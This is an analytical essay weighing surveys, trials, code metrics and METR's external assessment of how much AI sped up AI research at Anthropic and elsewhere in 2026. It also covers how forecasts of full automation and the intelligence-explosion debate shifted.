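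METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the question was worded. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

The survey is weak evidence for Greenblatt's forecast, though its results seem to support it strongly. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The survey's 1.3x figure for March 2025 falls in the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown, though among different people. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the respondents were exaggerating. METR's own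 staff, who know this research best, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

The best-known self-report came from Anthropic, which had been asking staff about their productivity and publishing the answers in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the survey for Opus 4.5, published in November 2025 and answered by fewer than 20 people, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. In comments shared by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, but pointed out that Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI R&D.

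In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported a speedup of about 4x, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. But it wrote that the acceleration of overall progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and was more in engineering execution than in research judgment.

The two statements measure different things, since the poll was about people's own output, while overall progress also depends on computing power. That explains only part of the gap. By Greenblatt's April formula, a true 4x for all technical staff would make overall progress about 1.75x as fast, which would be odd to describe as well short of 2x. More likely, the staff were reporting a different kind of gain from the one the formula uses. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI and imagine doing all of them by hand, the comparison that gives 3x in the dashboard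 example. If speed and value differ at Anthropic by as much as they did in METR's survey, a 4x gain in speed corresponds to a gain in value of between 1.9x and 2.7x.

Greenblatt's own estimates were lower. In April 2026 he put the engineering speed-up at about 1.4x for the start of the year and 1.6x for April, rising to about 1.75x with Mythos. These are one informed person's guesses, and he is in effect judging his own forecast, but they put engineering about half a year ahead of it. The curve he drew in September 2025, which rises from 1.2x to 60x at the superhuman coder, gives about 1.3x for the start of 2026 and 1.4x for April, and doesn't reach 1.75x until November.

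### Working back from code and experiments

Kwa estimates the speedup from how much code people merge rather than how productive they say they feel. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then a Cobb-Douglas model implies that their total output has grown by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than this model assumes.

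However, AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). The table applies Kwa's simplest model to each quarter, with and without a correction of that size.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Implied gain in output | After correcting for longer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.2x |
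| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.8x |
| Spring 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 2.1x |

Kwa's central guess for the spring is 2.5x, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with him. His number is further from Greenblatt's 1.75x than it looks, since it covers everything a researcher does, while Greenblatt's covers only engineering. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.7, a 1.75x engineering speed-up equals about 1.5x for all labour. Kwa's 2.5x for all labour would require a 3.7x engineering speed-up, close to the 4x ceiling Greenblatt set for 8-hour AIs.

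Unneeded code could explain some of this, and Kwa admits that researchers may be writing more of it because it has become fun. But the steepness of the rise supports his view. Code per contributor more than tripled between late 2025 and the spring, when AI was already writing most of it, and AI's code is unlikely to have become three times as wordy in half a year.

In answer to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, adding agents is equivalent to making the team about 1.7 times as large. The gain would be slightly smaller on Greenblatt's measure, because making a team 1.7 times as fast helps more than making it 1.7 times as large. Researchers who dislike the thought of losing colleagues will also name a lower percentage.

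The most recent experiment gets around developers' reluctance to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

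The 1.8x gain is from one model to another, so it doesn't directly measure the gain over having no AI. If Opus 4.6 already made engineers 1.4x as productive, which was Greenblatt's figure for the start of the year, and if the 1.8x applied to all engineering, the total would be about 2.5x. The second assumption is generous, because making a script faster is close to an ideal task for an agent, which can time each attempt and keep whatever works. If ordinary engineering gained only half as much, 40% instead of 80%, the total would be about 2x.

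In November 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited informal reports of a much larger speedup, in which Anthropic's staff said the company's internal models made them about 12x as productive. If the discount from speed to value is the same as in METR's survey, the value of their work rose to between 5.6x and 8x what it was, though the discount probably grows as agents make increasingly marginal tasks easy enough to be worth doing.

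Cotra, with help from Greenblatt on the modelling, also estimates a speedup of around 10x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the company had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before, and Cotra calculates how much faster researchers must have become to cause that. The result isn't separate evidence that engineers are faster. The 10x estimate is unsupported if something other than AI caused much of the acceleration, or if progress didn't really double.

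## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how people read the signs

In early 2026, estimates of how much AI was speeding up overall AI progress were slightly ahead of Greenblatt's forecast. In February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI was making progress 15–20% faster, and in April Greenblatt put the speed-up at 1.15x to 1.2x. He had predicted 1.1x for the start of 2027 and 1.15x for 8-hour AIs.

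Neither figure is a measurement. Greenblatt's matches the result of his April formula if AI makes a company's technical staff about 1.5 times as productive. His figure probably relies on the same discounts as his forecast. If so, their agreement can't show that the discounts are right.

Todd took a similar view that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. Revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. This seemed to be evidence of acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x. Even if both had kept growing at those rates, total growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

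### A doubling at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate AI R&D substantially before fully automating it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. This is nearly the same as the doubling that Greenblatt gave a 15% chance with 8-hour AIs.

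Anthropic told the public in August that AI hadn't yet made its research twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the catastrophic risk from them was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

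The best evidence on the question is METR's assessment, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

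The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x.

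Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support that explanation.

The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that the figure is 1.4x when models from other companies are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It is also possible that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors.

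Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

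### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

If overall progress is 1.9x as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7x as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. At the low end of METR's broader range, where overall progress is 1.3x as fast, AI alone would account for about 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's forecast. METR's central estimate is well above his range, so his forecast looks too low, though METR's assessment doesn't quite rule it out.

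A near-doubling of the pace isn't enough to show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't doing much research then. A new training method can evidently almost double the rate of progress on benchmarks, and another one could have contributed to the acceleration at Anthropic. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

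More computing power is the other obvious possible cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. When Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

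For example, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's April exponents (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute) attribute 55% of the resulting acceleration, measured in logarithms, to labour. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%.

The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic increased its experiment compute in step with AI's help. Anthropic had an incentive to do so, but that isn't evidence that it did, and METR's assessment doesn't verify how the company divided its compute. METR had planned to check one part of that division, the split between capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway.

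One could also object that AI should get credit for the extra compute if the company bought it only because AI had made it useful. This is fair if the question is how much AI has sped up AI progress, but it is less relevant to Greenblatt's estimate, which was about what faster labour would achieve without an extra increase in experiment compute. Even with Tadepalli's correction, just under half of a 1.9x acceleration is a speed-up of up to about 1.45x, which is still above the top of Greenblatt's range for the year.

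The correction has a larger effect on estimates of how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. With no extra compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula requires labour to go 5.3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiment compute rises in proportion, labour needs to go only 2.5 times as fast, which is also Kwa's central guess for Anthropic in the spring. Cotra adjusts upward instead. A formula much like Greenblatt's gives Cotra an initial range of 4x to 9x, which Cotra raises to about 10x because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of acceleration, AI must therefore contribute more than it did at the start just to maintain the new pace.

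### Was this still 8-hour AI?

Greenblatt's 1.15x estimate was for 8-hour AIs, and AI could have passed that level by the time METR found a doubling. If so, the estimate might still be right, and his mistake would be about how soon better AIs would arrive.

Greenblatt equated a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks with an 8-hour AI, and the best models had already passed that mark by the spring. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the longest would have reached about 50 hours by October, though Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure".

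Greenblatt defined the 8-hour AI by real tasks, though, and OpenAI's agents were still slightly short of that level in October. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been better. If they were only about as good as OpenAI's, AI at roughly the 8-hour level was speeding up progress by much more than 1.15x. Interpreting the speedup therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic's models did ordinary engineering work at the company, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that.

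AI was still a long way from replacing the researchers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change. On METR's central estimate, a large acceleration came while people were still doing essential parts of the work, which is earlier in the process than Greenblatt had thought likely.

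The index may not measure what Greenblatt forecast. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have accelerated less. If AI contributed partly by producing training data, that part of its contribution came through a route he left out of his arithmetic.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

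This is much closer to the situation Greenblatt described in September 2025, in which engineering has changed greatly but overall progress is hardly faster. It also fits METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole. But DeepMind was assessing itself, and no outside group had the kind of access there that METR had at Anthropic.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim and the October report could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, AI could be doing a large share of the work while only keeping progress at its old pace. Alternatively, the situation may have changed since the data for the October report were collected, or Kavukcuoglu's remark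 may have been less precise than the report. The report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it gives measurements.

### How the forecasts moved

In November 2025, Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's expectation that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. His doubt still looks right, since early 2027 is weeks away and AI can't yet carry out the central parts of model training by itself.

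Even so, his own timelines have shortened. In April 2026 he raised his probability that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, mainly because AI had become very good at software tasks that are easy to check. In August his median was about 2030–31, a year or two earlier than his 2025 estimates implied.

Greenblatt helped with the modelling for an essay in which Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, though this doesn't mean he agrees with its conclusions. Cotra thought the assessment pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team. Kokotajlo, who leads that team at the AI Futures Project, had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2029 by September 2025. In November 2026 the project returned its timeline to 2027.

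Greenblatt's September 2025 model helps explain a move of that size. Its curve links AI's effect on overall progress to the time left until the superhuman coder, so a higher estimate of the current speed-up brings that milestone much closer. The table shows the model's results when it starts in October 2026 from four different speed-ups, with his other settings unchanged.

| AI's effect on overall progress in October 2026 | Superhuman coder arrives |
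|---|---|
| 1.2x, the top of Greenblatt's April estimate | around August 2028 |
| 1.45x, if AI caused half of a 1.9x acceleration | late 2027 |
| 1.7x, if AI caused 80% of it | mid-2027 |
| 2x, if AI alone doubled progress | spring 2027 |

These dates assume, as Greenblatt's curve does, that the speed-up reaches 1.7x only after AI has covered most of the distance to the superhuman coder. METR's result partly undermines this assumption. If day-long agents can speed up progress this much, a high speed-up no longer means that the superhuman coder is near, and the dates in the lower rows are too early. Full automation of AI R&D would come later still.

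The case for an early date also depends on whether anything will slow the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis, so it is hard to know how thoroughly METR could rule out bottlenecks.

### The argument about the intelligence explosion

In his September post, Greenblatt also predicted how some people would react if AI made engineers perhaps three times as fast, but hadn't fully automated their work or made them more than eight times as fast. He expected them to say that the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that might follow once AI takes over AI research, had already happened and was harmless.

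Greenblatt thought this would be a mistake, because a fourfold gain for engineers wouldn't count against a prediction about fully automated research. But such a gain would look so impressive that people would confuse it with full automation. Some would also want a reason to keep their existing opinion. He compared this to the way people call existing systems AGI and then conclude that AGI has arrived without the predicted consequences.

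He expected the same confusion to lead others, particularly inside AI companies, to the opposite conclusion. They would see engineers' work changing and predict full automation within months, when a better-informed person would think it unlikely within a year. He thought this period would probably last more than a year and bring repeated false alarms. Still, he wrote that strong concern about the next two years would be justified at such a time, and that it might be extremely hard to rule out serious danger from the next training run.

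Several predictions from November 2026 resemble these alarms. On the 6th, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Three days later, Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who had doubted in the spring that a large acceleration was under way. Todd now extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

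These alarms only partly match what Greenblatt described. They come from people outside the AI companies, who speak of about a year, whereas he expected people to speak of months. They also respond to METR's evidence of faster progress across Anthropic, whereas he was worried about people who would see faster engineering and infer that AI progress as a whole had sped up. None of the predicted dates has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the alarms are false. The clearest prediction from inside a company is still Anthropic's, for early 2027, but Anthropic made it before the period Greenblatt had in mind.

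The opposite reaction is to claim that an intelligence explosion has taken place and done no harm. There is no comparably clear example of this from 2026, with a name and a date attached. DeepMind's October report comes closest, but it only denies a significant speed-up at one company. The argument may become more common if progress stays at twice its old rate for a year or two without any obvious disaster.

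A commenter on the September post expected a much weaker public reaction than Greenblatt did, at least until AI had fully automated AI R&D. The commenter thought most people had long wanted to hear that the intelligence explosion was a false alarm, and would accept that argument whether or not it was right. The November reactions don't test this, because Cotra, Mowshowitz and Todd all write about AI for a living. METR's findings did reach ordinary readers through the Associated Press. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, presumably to obtain evidence the public can't see.
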